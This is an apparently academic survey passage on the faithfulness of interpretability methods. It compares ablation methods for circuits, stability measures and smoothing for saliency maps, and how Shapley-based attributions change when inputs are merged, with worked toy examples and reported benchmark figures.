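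The second circuit completes variable names in Python docstrings, in a four-layer model without MLPs. The original paper reported that the circuit gave the right answer on 58 per cent of prompts, compared with 56 per cent for the full model. That test ablated nodes at every token position, although the circuit is defined at specific positions. Restricting the circuit to those positions sharply lowered its score. With edge ablation, the circuit performed much better under mean ablation than under resample ablation.

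The third circuit recalls which of three sports a famous athlete plays, in Pythia 2.8B. Changing from mean to resample ablation reduced its accuracy to zero, partly because the two methods have different baselines. With every part mean-ablated, the model is right by chance a third of the time, whereas resampled activations always come from an athlete in another sport. Miller and colleagues add that this does not refute the original study, which aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact rather than to find the full circuit. Ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance under both methods.

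Which circuit counts as correct can depend on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues found this even in Tracr models, small transformers whose weights come from a written program, so that the correct circuit should be clear. One program computes what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its edges carries only the position of each token, which does not vary between inputs. Resampling therefore preserves this information and the edge is unnecessary, whereas zero ablation destroys it and the edge is essential. Conmy and colleagues had earlier used zero ablation to define the correct circuits but tested three search algorithms that used resampling, with disappointing results. When Miller and colleagues used resampling and edges throughout, all three algorithms recovered the circuits perfectly.

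A faithfulness score thus depends on both the circuit and the method of removal. Comparing a circuit of heads with a circuit of neurons requires using the same method for both, because otherwise the task changes along with the units.

### Circuits against statistical tests

A score of 87 per cent also leaves open what would count as good enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the question into three strict statistical tests:

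- **Equivalence.** On a random input, the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to outperform each other. Shi and colleagues allowed the probability to differ from one half by up to 0.1.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to that of the full model.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

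Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits. Two circuits from Tracr models passed all three tests. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed independence and minimality, and the Python circuit passed only minimality. The IOI circuit failed all three, as did a GPT-2 circuit that completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. Removing about half the edges of this last circuit, or a fifth of those in the IOI circuit, had little effect on faithfulness. Passing the first two tests means only that the data did not refute the circuit, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real failure.

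The two GPT-2 circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90 per cent of the model's edges. But one comparison again depended on the ablation method. With resampled activations, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out either GPT-2 circuit alone, which makes little sense if damage measures importance. This did not happen with zero ablation.

### Benchmarks and results since 2025

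The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, presented by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, standardises these choices. It fixes the tasks, the models and the alternative input for each test item, and it scores every circuit by resample ablation. It also separates two aims that researchers had often run together. Let f(k) be the recovered performance of a circuit that keeps a fraction k of the model's edges. The two scores are

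CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards finding the parts that help with a task. The circuit-model distance (CMD), which is best at 0, rewards matching the model, including the parts that hurt its performance. Only CMD measures faithfulness in the sense of agreement with the model. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that the best CPR for IOI in GPT-2 in a follow-up competition was 2.43, whereas a circuit that matched the model perfectly at every size would score 1.

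The benchmark showed that some search methods are much better than others under equal conditions. On IOI in GPT-2, random circuits had a CMD of 0.75 and the best methods about 0.02. It did not show which ablation is right. For one fast search method, resampling gave a CMD of 0.03, against 0.29 with means and 0.30 with constants chosen to do the least harm. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because they also used resampling to score the circuits. They also included a model trained to contain a known circuit, where they could check the edges directly. There the same method did slightly better with means (0.78, where 1 is perfect) than with resampling (0.73). The difference is small and comes from one model, but resampling no longer had a large advantage. The 2025 competition also used resample ablation to score all its entries.

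Later results suggest that the choice of ablation method matters less when researchers remove only a small part of a model. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ablated circuits for six tasks in five models. Accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLPs, and at 0.80 or more for circuits of neurons. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples that every sum should be one too high. Ablating a few heads made the model return to ordinary addition, whether the replacements were zeros, means or input-specific values.

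Keeping only the circuit means replacing most of the network, and the results still depend on how it is replaced. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits had accuracies between 0.14 and 0.68 under mean ablation, but the larger models failed almost completely under zero ablation. Under resample ablation, circuits did slightly better on the kind of input they came from, and this difference was statistically significant in every model, but under mean ablation it was not significant in any.

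### Activations that the model never meets

A more basic objection to all these experiments is that the output may change because removing a part creates an unusual input or value, rather than because the part is missing. Deleting a word can leave an ungrammatical sentence, and mean ablation in the toy model set b to 0.5, a value that b never takes on any text.

Mueller and colleagues favour resampling partly because it gives each component only values that it would have on a real input. This answers the objection for single components but not for combinations of them. Suppose the toy model had two copies of b. They would have the same value on every real text, but resampling only one could leave one copy indicating that the text mentions a marathon and the other indicating that it does not.

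Another reply is to measure the strangeness and subtract it. For each circuit, Li and Subramani also knocked out a random set of components of the same size and type, and they defined

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

Necessity would be near zero if any large disturbance did as much damage as removing the circuit. For circuits of heads and MLPs found by one search method, it averaged 0.56 under zero ablation and 0.59 under mean ablation. For circuits found by a second method, it averaged only 0.11 and 0.14. In these results, necessity depended far more on the search method than on the type of ablation.

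A stricter test, causal scrubbing, also checks whether each part does what the explanation claims. If the explanation is that a component detects even numbers, the tester replaces its activation with one from another input with an even number, and the output should not change. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that its circuits, which come from models trained to have few non-zero weights, do not fully meet this standard. The study used mean ablation despite known objections, because resampling made good scores easier to reach but produced less complete circuits. A later replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, presents evidence that the circuits do not match the models' true computations. Causal scrubbing and resampling test only a sample of replacements, whereas a proof could cover every value in a given range.

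## Stability under small changes of the input

Changing the input slightly and recomputing the explanation is a gentler test than ablation. If we add noise too faint to see to a photograph and the prediction stays the same, most people would expect the map of important pixels to stay about the same too.

### Measures of stability

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, trace the first formal measure to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who argued in 2018 that similar inputs should lead to similar explanations. Let φ(x) be the list of scores for an input x, and let ‖v‖ be the length of a list v, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The measure is a local Lipschitz ratio:

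max over x′ of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here x′ ranges over inputs near x that the model puts in the same class. A ratio of 100 means that the scores can change 100 times as much as the input. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, prefer max-sensitivity, which is the largest change in the scores within a distance r:

max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r of ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖

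Agarwal and colleagues object that a measure based on inputs alone ignores how the model processes them. They take the relative change in the scores, ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖, dividing entry by entry, and compare it with one of three other changes:

- **Relative input stability** divides it by ‖(x − x′) / x‖.
- **Relative representation stability** divides it by ‖(h(x) − h(x′)) / h(x)‖, where h(x) is a list of hidden activations.
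- **Relative output stability** divides it by ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖, where z(x) is the list of logits.

Each measure is the maximum of a ratio over nearby inputs, and the divisor has a small minimum value to prevent division by zero. Despite the measures' names, high values mean that the explanation is unstable.

A method that gives the same scores for every input would be perfectly stable, so Yeh and colleagues also measure infidelity:

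infidelity = average over I of (I·φ(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²

I is a list of amounts to subtract from the input, and I·φ(x) multiplies each amount by the score of its unit and adds up the results. The sum is a prediction of how far the output will fall, and infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction. The explanation with the lowest infidelity depends on the changes used for I. It is the gradient for tiny changes to one pixel at a time, and it amounts to leave-one-out for deleting one pixel at a time.

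The explanation with the lowest infidelity can also be the least stable. Yeh and colleagues compared seven explanations on ImageNet photographs, including one they had designed to minimise infidelity when square patches are removed. It had an infidelity of 0.04, against 0.15 to 0.25 for the others, but also the highest max-sensitivity, 1.33.

Low infidelity also helped people in a study with 16 participants, who had to work out whether a model relied on a picture or on the caption beside it. They were right 88 per cent of the time with the lowest-infidelity explanation, and did about as well as chance with the other three. But the lowest-infidelity explanation had an advantage, because the changes that defined it removed one half of the image at a time, and the caption filled exactly one half.

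### A model whose gradient jumps

Similar inputs should get similar explanations only if the model processes them similarly. Agarwal and colleagues give an example of a small network in which some slightly changed inputs kept the same predicted class, but their hidden activations looked like those of the other class. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) quotes a more careful definition, which requires stability only under minor variations in "unimportant features". However, applying this definition requires already knowing which features are unimportant, which is what the explanation is meant to show.

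A model with two pixels shows how a faithful explanation can be unstable. It adds up their brightness but counts the brighter pixel twice:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The ReLU function, max(0, ·), makes the model piecewise linear. The gradient is (2, 1) where the first pixel is brighter, since f = 2x₁ + x₂ there, and (1, 2) where the second is brighter.

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
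| Pixels | (0.51, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.51) |
| Output | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |

The inputs are 0.014 apart and the gradients 1.41 apart, so the ratio is 100. If the pixels differed by 0.001 instead of 0.01, the ratio would be 1,000, and it has no upper limit. Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity partly for this reason, and in this example max-sensitivity never exceeds 1.41. But the gradient is right at both inputs. Brightening the first pixel slightly raises the output twice as fast at A as at B, so an explanation that stayed the same would be wrong about at least one of them.

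The relative measures disagree about this pair. Relative input stability is about 40. If the hidden activations are x₁, x₂ and max(0, x₁ − x₂), relative representation stability is only 1.1, because the last activation falls from 0.01 to zero, a change of 100 per cent. The outputs are identical, so relative output stability uses its minimum denominator, and if that is 0.001, the result is over 1,100. The output measure gives a faithful explanation a very poor score, while the representation measure reflects the model's switch from one rule to another. However, the representation measure can be too lenient, since a fall from 0.01 to zero counts as a large change whether or not it matters.

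In other cases the instability comes from the method alone. The model f = x₁ + x₂ has no switch, and its gradient is (1, 1) everywhere. A method that multiplies the gradient by the input and then highlights only the pixel with the highest score will highlight the first pixel at A and the second at B, although the scores change by only 0.01.

Random sampling can also make scores unstable. Many methods estimate the effect of removing a unit by averaging the output over randomly drawn replacements. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, show that the average is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of samples is at least

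2B² ln(2/δ) / ε²

where B is the largest size of the output. For an output of at most 1, an error of 0.05 and 95 per cent confidence, that is 2,952 samples for a single set of removed units. With fewer, the scores may change noticeably even if the input does not. Running the method again on the same input would expose this problem, whereas the jump between A and B would recur exactly.

### Attacks on saliency maps

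Researchers studying instability first looked for the worst case. As Lin and colleagues recount, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed in 2019 that minor changes to an image could substantially alter its saliency map without changing the prediction. Other researchers manipulated the network instead of the image, so that it produced almost any gradient map they wanted. In 2020 Slack and colleagues hid their models' reliance on sensitive features from LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that work by removing inputs.

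When an attack alters an image, the new plain gradient map is still the exact gradient at the altered image, just as (1, 2) is the exact gradient at B. But the attack does show that the map is not a reliable account of how the model treats images of that kind in general.

### Smoothing as coarse-graining over nearby inputs

SmoothGrad reduces such instability by adding random noise z to the input many times and averaging the gradients:

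φ_σ(x) = average over z of ∇f(x + z)

The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Smoothing is a form of coarse-graining that merges nearby inputs rather than neighbouring pixels. With σ = 0.1, the two-pixel model has a smoothed gradient of about (1.53, 1.47) at A and (1.47, 1.53) at B, and the ratio for this pair falls from 100 to about 6. At (0.8, 0.2), where one pixel is clearly brighter, the smoothed gradient is still almost exactly (2, 1). Smoothing therefore blurs only distinctions that are small compared with the noise.

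Whether this makes the explanation less faithful depends on what it has to predict. The table shows how much the output falls after four changes to input A.

| Change | Actual fall | Gradient's prediction | Smoothed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dim the first pixel by 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Dim the second pixel by 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Black out the first pixel | 0.52 | 1.02 | 0.78 |
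| Black out the second pixel | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

For small changes, the gradient is exact and smoothing introduces an error. But when whole pixels are blacked out, smoothing reduces the infidelity from 0.125 to 0.061, because the gradient at A poorly predicts the output once the first pixel is no longer the brighter one.

This helps reconcile two results that seem to conflict. Yeh and colleagues found that smoothing lowered infidelity, which they measured with large changes to the input. They prove that a smoothed map is no more sensitive than the original maps are on average around the input. They also prove that smoothing lowers infidelity under certain conditions, which are easier to meet when the explanation varies much faster than the model's response. On handwritten digits, smoothing the gradient lowered max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On the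 small photographs of CIFAR-10, infidelity fell from 15.99 to 13.94 while max-sensitivity stayed at 1.15.

Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, found a loss of fidelity instead, but they define fidelity as closeness to the original, unsmoothed map. They prove that the distance between the two maps is at most

Λσ√m

where m is the number of input values and Λ depends on the network's weights. Such a bound requires gradients that change gradually. In the two-pixel model, even the slightest smoothing can move the map by about 0.7 if the pixels are nearly equal. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance grew consistently with σ.

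In return, Ye and Farnia gain stability under changes to the training data, rather than to the input. They bound how much the map can change when one training example changes, and the bound shrinks towards zero as σ grows. To test this, they trained two networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet images and compared the 500 most important pixels in each network's map. With smoothing, the overlap (shared pixels divided by all pixels in either set) rose from 0.061 to 0.122, or from roughly 57 shared pixels to 109, so most of the pixels still differed. Some of this difference may be real, since two networks can rely on different evidence, and smoothing would then hide it. Ye and Farnia suggest prioritizing fidelity when debugging a model's mistakes, and stability when using a model to learn about the data.

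### The explanation gap

A smoothed map is the exact gradient of a different function, namely f averaged over nearby inputs. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, call such a function a surrogate. If f̃ is the surrogate, the explanation gap is

gap = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

Any reasonably well-behaved function is a sum of waves of different frequencies ω. If F(ω) and F̃(ω) are the amounts of each wave in f and f̃, the gap is proportional to

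∫ ω² |F(ω) − F̃(ω)|² dω

Smoothing mostly removes high frequencies, which the factor ω² weights most heavily. The gap is therefore large for networks that rely on sharp changes, which ReLU encourages.

Most methods never construct their surrogate, so Mehrpanah and colleagues use a substitute for the gap, which is how far a method shifts the average spatial frequency of a map from that of the plain gradient. Grainy maps have a high average frequency. They also trained networks with a smooth version of ReLU, (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βx)), with β = 0.9. The table gives results, in units of 0.0001, for networks trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

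| Method | Frequency, ReLU | Shift, ReLU | Frequency, rounded | Shift, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

Grad-CAM produces coarse maps from a late layer of the network. The rounded network's plain gradient is smoother than either of the processed maps for the ReLU network, and it involves no surrogate. But it does not help explain a ReLU network that is already in use.

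The substitute measure is also weak evidence of faithfulness. Mehrpanah and colleagues consider it an advantage that moving or rotating a map does not change the measure. But moving a whole map 20 pixels to the left would assign its scores to the wrong pixels and still give a frequency shift of zero.

### Training models to have stabler maps

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, also change the model. For a network with one layer, f(x) = H(w·x), they prove that

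‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ ≤ max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖

where φ is the gradient and H″ measures how sharply the activation function H bends. The bound suggests making networks less curved, but it gives no guarantee for ReLU, whose bend is infinitely sharp.

The study builds on adversarial training, which repeatedly searches for the small perturbation that most increases the model's error and trains the model on the perturbed image. It compared ordinary networks, adversarially trained networks, and adversarially trained networks with an extra block that blurs an early layer's activations and adds the result back. For each dataset, the tests used 1,000 images that all three networks classified correctly.

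When they added noise to the images, the maps of the ordinary networks changed most and those of the networks with blurring changed least. Relative output stability told a different story. These are the values for the plain gradient, where lower is better:

| Dataset | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
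| Imagenette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made this measure worse, and blurring only partly reversed this. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that explanations can fluctuate even when the logits hardly change. Part of the effect may come from how the measure is calculated. Adversarial training makes logits respond less to noise, which shrinks the divisor, and it produces sparser maps, in which tiny scores can change by a large percentage.

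Blurring mostly preserved faithfulness in a deletion test, although the score for integrated gradients on Fashion-MNIST fell from 0.31 to 0.28. Accuracy fell more. On Imagenette it was 96.3 per cent for the ordinary network, 70.8 with adversarial training, and 66.6 with both adversarial training and blurring.

Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students to rate the maps from 1 to 5. The average rating for whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 for the ordinary networks, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with blurring. These ratings are evidence that the maps are plausible, but the students could not check whether the maps were faithful.

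### Bounds for attributions that remove inputs

Leave-one-out and Shapley values compare the model's outputs with and without certain inputs, so they do not depend on the gradient at a single point. In the two-pixel model, with missing pixels replaced by black, the Shapley values are (0.77, 0.75) at A and (0.75, 0.77) at B. They change twice as much as the input does, while the gradient changes 100 times as much.

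Lin and colleagues prove that this kind of stability is general. Suppose that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. If a fixed baseline replaces the removed units, or values drawn without regard to the remaining units, then for leave-one-out and Shapley values

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ 2√d · L · ‖x − x′‖

where d is the number of units. For the two-pixel model, L is √5 and the bound allows the scores to change 6.3 times as much as the input. Gradient methods need a stronger assumption for a comparable guarantee, namely a limit on how fast the gradient itself changes, which the two-pixel model violates.

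The replacements can also come from values that are typical given the remaining units. L then becomes L + 2BM, where B again limits the size of the output and M limits how fast the distribution of typical values changes with the remaining units. M can be very large if units are strongly correlated. In one experiment with two identical inputs, the bound was infinite, although the scores changed only by a finite amount.

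These conditional replacements give more stable scores when the model changes than when the input changes. Lin and colleagues compared two models with weights (5, 0, 3, 1) and (0, 5, 3, 1) on data where the first two inputs are always equal, so the models give the same output. Their Shapley values were nearly identical with conditional replacements but could differ greatly with a fixed baseline. This stability has a drawback too, because the scores do not show that one model ignores the second input and the other ignores the first.

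The bounds hold for every input, but they are often far larger than the changes that occur, and L is hard to compute for realistic networks. They still suggest that lowering L could make explanations more stable. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, tends to lower L. Lin and colleagues found that it made Shapley values more stable on wine-quality data and three image datasets, although strong weight decay reduced accuracy on Imagenette.

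The scores depend on the model, so their stability does not come merely from ignoring it. When Lin and colleagues replaced all the weights of the wine-quality network with random ones, the correlation between old and new scores was about zero for the removal methods and about 0.5 for integrated gradients.

The theorem also holds for groups of inputs if d is the number of groups. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the factor 2√d is 448 for single pixels and 28 for patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The factor is smaller for patches because there are fewer scores. The proof gives the same limit, 2L‖x − x′‖, on the change in any single pixel or patch score. Pixel scores and patch scores can therefore both be stable and still disagree.

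## Feature attributions when inputs are grouped or binned

Many attribution methods are based on Shapley values. For these values, simple arithmetic shows how much the scores of pixels and patches can disagree, and for which models. Coarsening can also merge a feature's values rather than the features themselves, for example by replacing a person's exact age with an age range, and this also changes the scores.

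### Shapley values as shares of interactions

Lloyd Shapley devised the value in 1953 to divide the winnings of a team of players. When researchers use it to explain a model, the players are the input units. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the units in S are present, minus its output when none are. With n units, the Shapley value of unit i is

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

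where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The factor in square brackets is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the units in S come before i. Shapley values are the only scores with four properties, which *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) lists. They add up to the output, units with the same effect get the same score, a unit without any effect gets zero, and the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. But the definition applies at any scale, to words as well as tokens and to images as well as pixels, so these properties do not help anyone choose the units.

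In the toy model, the output rises from 0 to 1 when the last of the three words is added. Each word is last in two of the six possible orders, so each scores 1/3.

There is a second way to calculate the same numbers, which makes the effect of merging easier to see. The interaction of a set of units is the part of the output that the set's smaller subsets do not already account for:

I(S) = v(S) − the interactions of all smaller subsets of S

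The toy model has a single interaction, of size 1, among all three words. Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, prove that the Shapley value divides each interaction equally among its members:

φ(i) = Σ I(S) / |S|, over every S that contains i

This again gives each word 1/3. The earlier comparison model, n + y + m − 2, has three interactions of size 1, one for each word, so each word scores 1. Shapley values therefore distinguish two models that have identical leave-one-out scores.

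### The merging rule

Merging "New" and "York" into one unit leaves two units. Each is last in one of the two orders, so each scores 1/2. The score for "New York" falls from 2/3 to 1/2, and the score for "Marathon" rises from 1/3 to 1/2, although "Marathon" itself is unchanged.

The same reasoning works for any model. Take an interaction of size 1 among t units, of which m belong to the group that is about to be merged. As separate units, those m receive 1/t each and m/t in total. After the merger the interaction has t − m + 1 members, namely the merged unit and the t − m units outside it, so the merged unit receives 1/(t − m + 1). The difference is

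m/t − 1/(t − m + 1) = (m − 1)(t − m) / (t(t − m + 1))

This is zero if the group contains only one member of the interaction (m = 1) or all of them (m = t). For any m in between, merging always reduces the group's share. For example, if a model responds only to a combination of ten words, merging five of them reduces their joint share from 1/2 to 1/6.

If a model combines its inputs only in pairs, adding the Shapley values of any group of inputs gives the same result as merging the group into a single input and computing its Shapley value. The two results can differ only when the model has interactions among three or more inputs.

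The rule matters in practice because of tokenizers. Suppose a model responds only when a text contains both "Catalonia" and "votes", and the tokenizer splits "Catalonia" in two but leaves "votes" whole. Adding up token scores gives "Catalonia" 2/3 and "votes" 1/3, while scoring whole words directly gives each 1/2. The first result makes "Catalonia" look twice as important only because the tokenizer splits it.

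Changing the attribution formula cannot remove the problem entirely. Suppose that scores must add up to the output, and that units with interchangeable roles must score the same at whatever resolution the analyst chooses. In the toy model, "marathon" must then score 1/3 among three words but 1/2 when its two neighbours merge into one unit, so no method that meets both conditions can keep its score fixed.

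### Banzhaf and Owen values

Other methods give up one of these conditions. The Banzhaf value averages a unit's contribution over all combinations of the other units, weighted equally, instead of over all orders. In the toy model, "New" can join four combinations of the other two words and changes the output in only one, so it scores 1/4. Each unit in a set S receives I(S)/2^(|S|−1) from that set's interaction, which is why merging a pair of units preserves their total score. If an interaction of t units includes both, it has t − 1 units after the merger, so the merged unit receives 1/2^(t−2) of it, twice the 1/2^(t−1) that each member of the pair received before.

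This does not extend to larger groups. Three words with 1/4 each have a total of 3/4, but the whole text as a single unit scores 1, so Banzhaf values need not add up to the output. Merging the other two words also still changes the score of "marathon", from 1/4 to 1/2. The scores could be rescaled to a fixed total, and *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time* (2013) notes that Banzhaf's own index did this by dividing by the sum over all players. But in the toy model, rescaling gives 1/3 per word before the merger and 1/2 per unit after it, so the merged pair's score again differs from the sum of its words' scores, which is 2/3.

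The Owen value takes the grouping as given. It first divides the output among the groups using Shapley values, then divides each group's share among its members. If "New" and "York" form a group, the group gets 1/2 and each of its words gets 1/4.

| Method | "New" and "York" added | "New York" as one unit | "marathon", before → after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 2 | 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Shapley | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 → 1/2 |
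| Banzhaf | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 → 1/2 |
| Owen, with "New York" as a group | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 → 1/2 |

The Owen value looks best in this table, but its scores depend on which group the analyst supplies. With "York marathon" as the group, "New" would score 1/2 and the other words 1/4 each. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Owen value also violates symmetry. "York" and "marathon" play the same role in the toy model, but with "New York" as the group, "York" scores half as much as "marathon". The Owen value makes the group and word scores agree by building the analyst's grouping into the word scores.

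Another possible requirement is that a group's score must not depend on how the remaining units are grouped. In *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) study this for training data, where Shapley values measure how much each example improves a model and could determine what the example's owner is paid. If a company's whole dataset counts as one unit, the company can often earn more by dividing the data among subsidiaries, which they call a shell company attack. They prove that splitting a dataset raises its expected total under a condition on how performance levels off as data accumulate. In the toy model, splitting "New York" also raises its total, from 1/2 to 2/3.

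They propose scoring a group by adding up its members' individual Shapley values. They prove that this sum is the only group score that both satisfies versions of Shapley's four properties and doesn't depend on how the other items are grouped. Their version of symmetry compares only groups of equal size, member by member, so "New York" and "marathon" no longer have to get the same score. The sum works well for training examples, which are already separate items. It helps less with text, because the theorem assumes the smallest units have already been chosen, and a sum over tokens still differs from a sum over words.

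### A score for coalitions

Zheng and colleagues start from the same conflict between levels but define a new score for a group, or coalition, S:

c(S) = Σ (|S| / |T|) · I(T), over every T that contains all of S

Only interactions that involve the whole coalition count, and the coalition receives a share in proportion to its number of members. They then prove that

sum of the members' Shapley values = c(S) + Σ (|T ∩ S| / |T|) · I(T)

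where the last sum runs over the interactions that involve some members of S but not all. Zheng and colleagues call this last sum the conflict. If a model always uses the members of S together, the conflict is zero and the Shapley values add up to the coalition's score.

The theorem is correct, but c(S) is not the Shapley value of a merged unit, and the two can differ in either direction. Here are the scores for "New York" in the toy model and in a model that responds to "New" alone:

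| Model responds to | Shapley values added | Shapley value after merging | c(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three words | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| "New" alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Zheng and colleagues' theorem measures whether the model treats a group as a group, which is useful for deciding what to merge. It gives no conflict in the toy model, where merging changes the Shapley value, and a conflict of 1 in the other model, where merging changes nothing. So the theorem does not explain why Shapley values change when an analyst merges units.

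For that purpose, Zheng and colleagues propose a score Q(S), the share of the interaction strength involving members of a group S that comes from interactions containing all of S. They tested it on small networks trained to reproduce 20 artificial functions with known interactions. Q averaged 0.95 for groups that the functions always used whole, 0.59 for groups sometimes used whole, and 0.01 for groups never used whole.

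Nobody knows the right answer for real language models, and the evidence consists of examples. In a film review, the phrase "mesmerizing performances" had a Q of 0.74 in BERT and 0.75 in LLaMA. In another review, "rivaling blair", which splits the title *Blair Witch*, had a Q of 0.43 in BERT. The difference is in the expected direction, but agreement with a reader's sense of where phrases begin and end shows plausibility more than faithfulness.

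Q also depends on how one describes the interactions. Zheng and colleagues allow AND interactions, which need all their members, and OR interactions, which need any one of them. Take a model that outputs 1 if a review contains "boring" or "disappointing" or both. With one OR interaction between the two words, Q is 1. AND interactions describe the same outputs equally well, with values of 1 for each word and −1 for the pair, but then Q is 1/3. The method uses whichever description has the smallest total interaction strength, here the OR. That criterion is reasonable, but it reflects the analyst's preference rather than a fact about the network.

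Sivill and Flach had proposed letting the model determine the groups two years earlier. In Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, the example is the function

f = x₁ + 2x₂x₃

with all three inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of 0. Each input has a Shapley value of 1, yet setting x₂ to zero lowers the output by 2 and setting x₁ to zero lowers it by only 1. Their algorithm searches for inputs that interact, puts x₂ and x₃ together and gives the pair a score of 2. No interaction then crosses from one group to another, so m is either 0 or t for every interaction, and the score of each group is simply what it contributes on its own. On the toy model, however, the method would put all three words into one group with a score of 1. That is correct, but it says only that the text as a whole produced the output. In a language model where most words interact, the result would be similar.

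### Regions of an image

For images, a segmentation algorithm usually chooses the groups. LIME uses one to divide a picture into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, without using any information about the model. It then blanks out random selections of patches, records the model's outputs, and fits a linear formula with one weight per patch.

Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, measured how much this algorithm matters. They trained a network to recognise malaria in images of blood cells, which it did with 96 per cent accuracy. For 85 infected cells that the network had classified correctly, they compared LIME's most important patch with the area that a person had marked as the sign of infection. The overlap ranged widely:

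| Segmentation algorithm | Mean overlap |
|---|---|
| Quick-Shift, LIME's default | 0.52 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 |
| Quick-Shift, tuned | 0.89 |
| SLIC | 0.96 |
| Compact-Watershed | 0.98 |

The network and the images were the same throughout, so the differences come from the patches. But the table does not show which explanation is most faithful, because the researchers tuned the segmentation settings to maximise overlap with the human markings, and a network can recognise infected cells by something a person would not mark. The experiment does show that a user who accepts LIME's default patches may see a rather different explanation from one who tunes them.

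Gradients do not have this problem. When all pixels in a patch brighten together, the derivative of the output is the sum of the pixels' own derivatives, because interactions vanish for sufficiently small changes. A patch's score is therefore the same whether it is computed directly or from the pixel scores. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use this property in *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks*, where they average gradients within superpixels. This averaging made the maps of separately trained networks more alike. But gradients poorly predict the effect of removing a whole patch, as they did the effect of blacking out a pixel in the two-pixel model.

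Some broader conclusions may also hold when the regions change. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) examine whether a medical model relies on signs of a patient's sex when diagnosing disease. They rank the regions of an image by importance for the diagnostic model and for a second model trained to predict sex, then correlate the rankings over a whole dataset. They report that these correlations were stable whether the regions came from a square grid, superpixels or an anatomical atlas. Their method avoids the merging problem because it averages one pixel map within each region instead of recomputing the scores. Averaging over many images removes much of the remaining variation.

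### Coarser values of the same feature

In a table of data about people, the units are usually columns such as age, education and race. An analyst can keep every column and still lower the resolution by recording values less precisely.

A simple example shows why binning changes the scores. Suppose a model outputs a person's age, and SHAP, the standard software for estimating Shapley values, compares each person with a background group aged 30, 40, 50 and 60. The group's average age is 45, so age contributes −15 for a 30-year-old. If binning replaces 30 and 40 with 35, and 50 and 60 with 55, the average is still 45, but the 30-year-old now counts as 35, so age contributes only −10.

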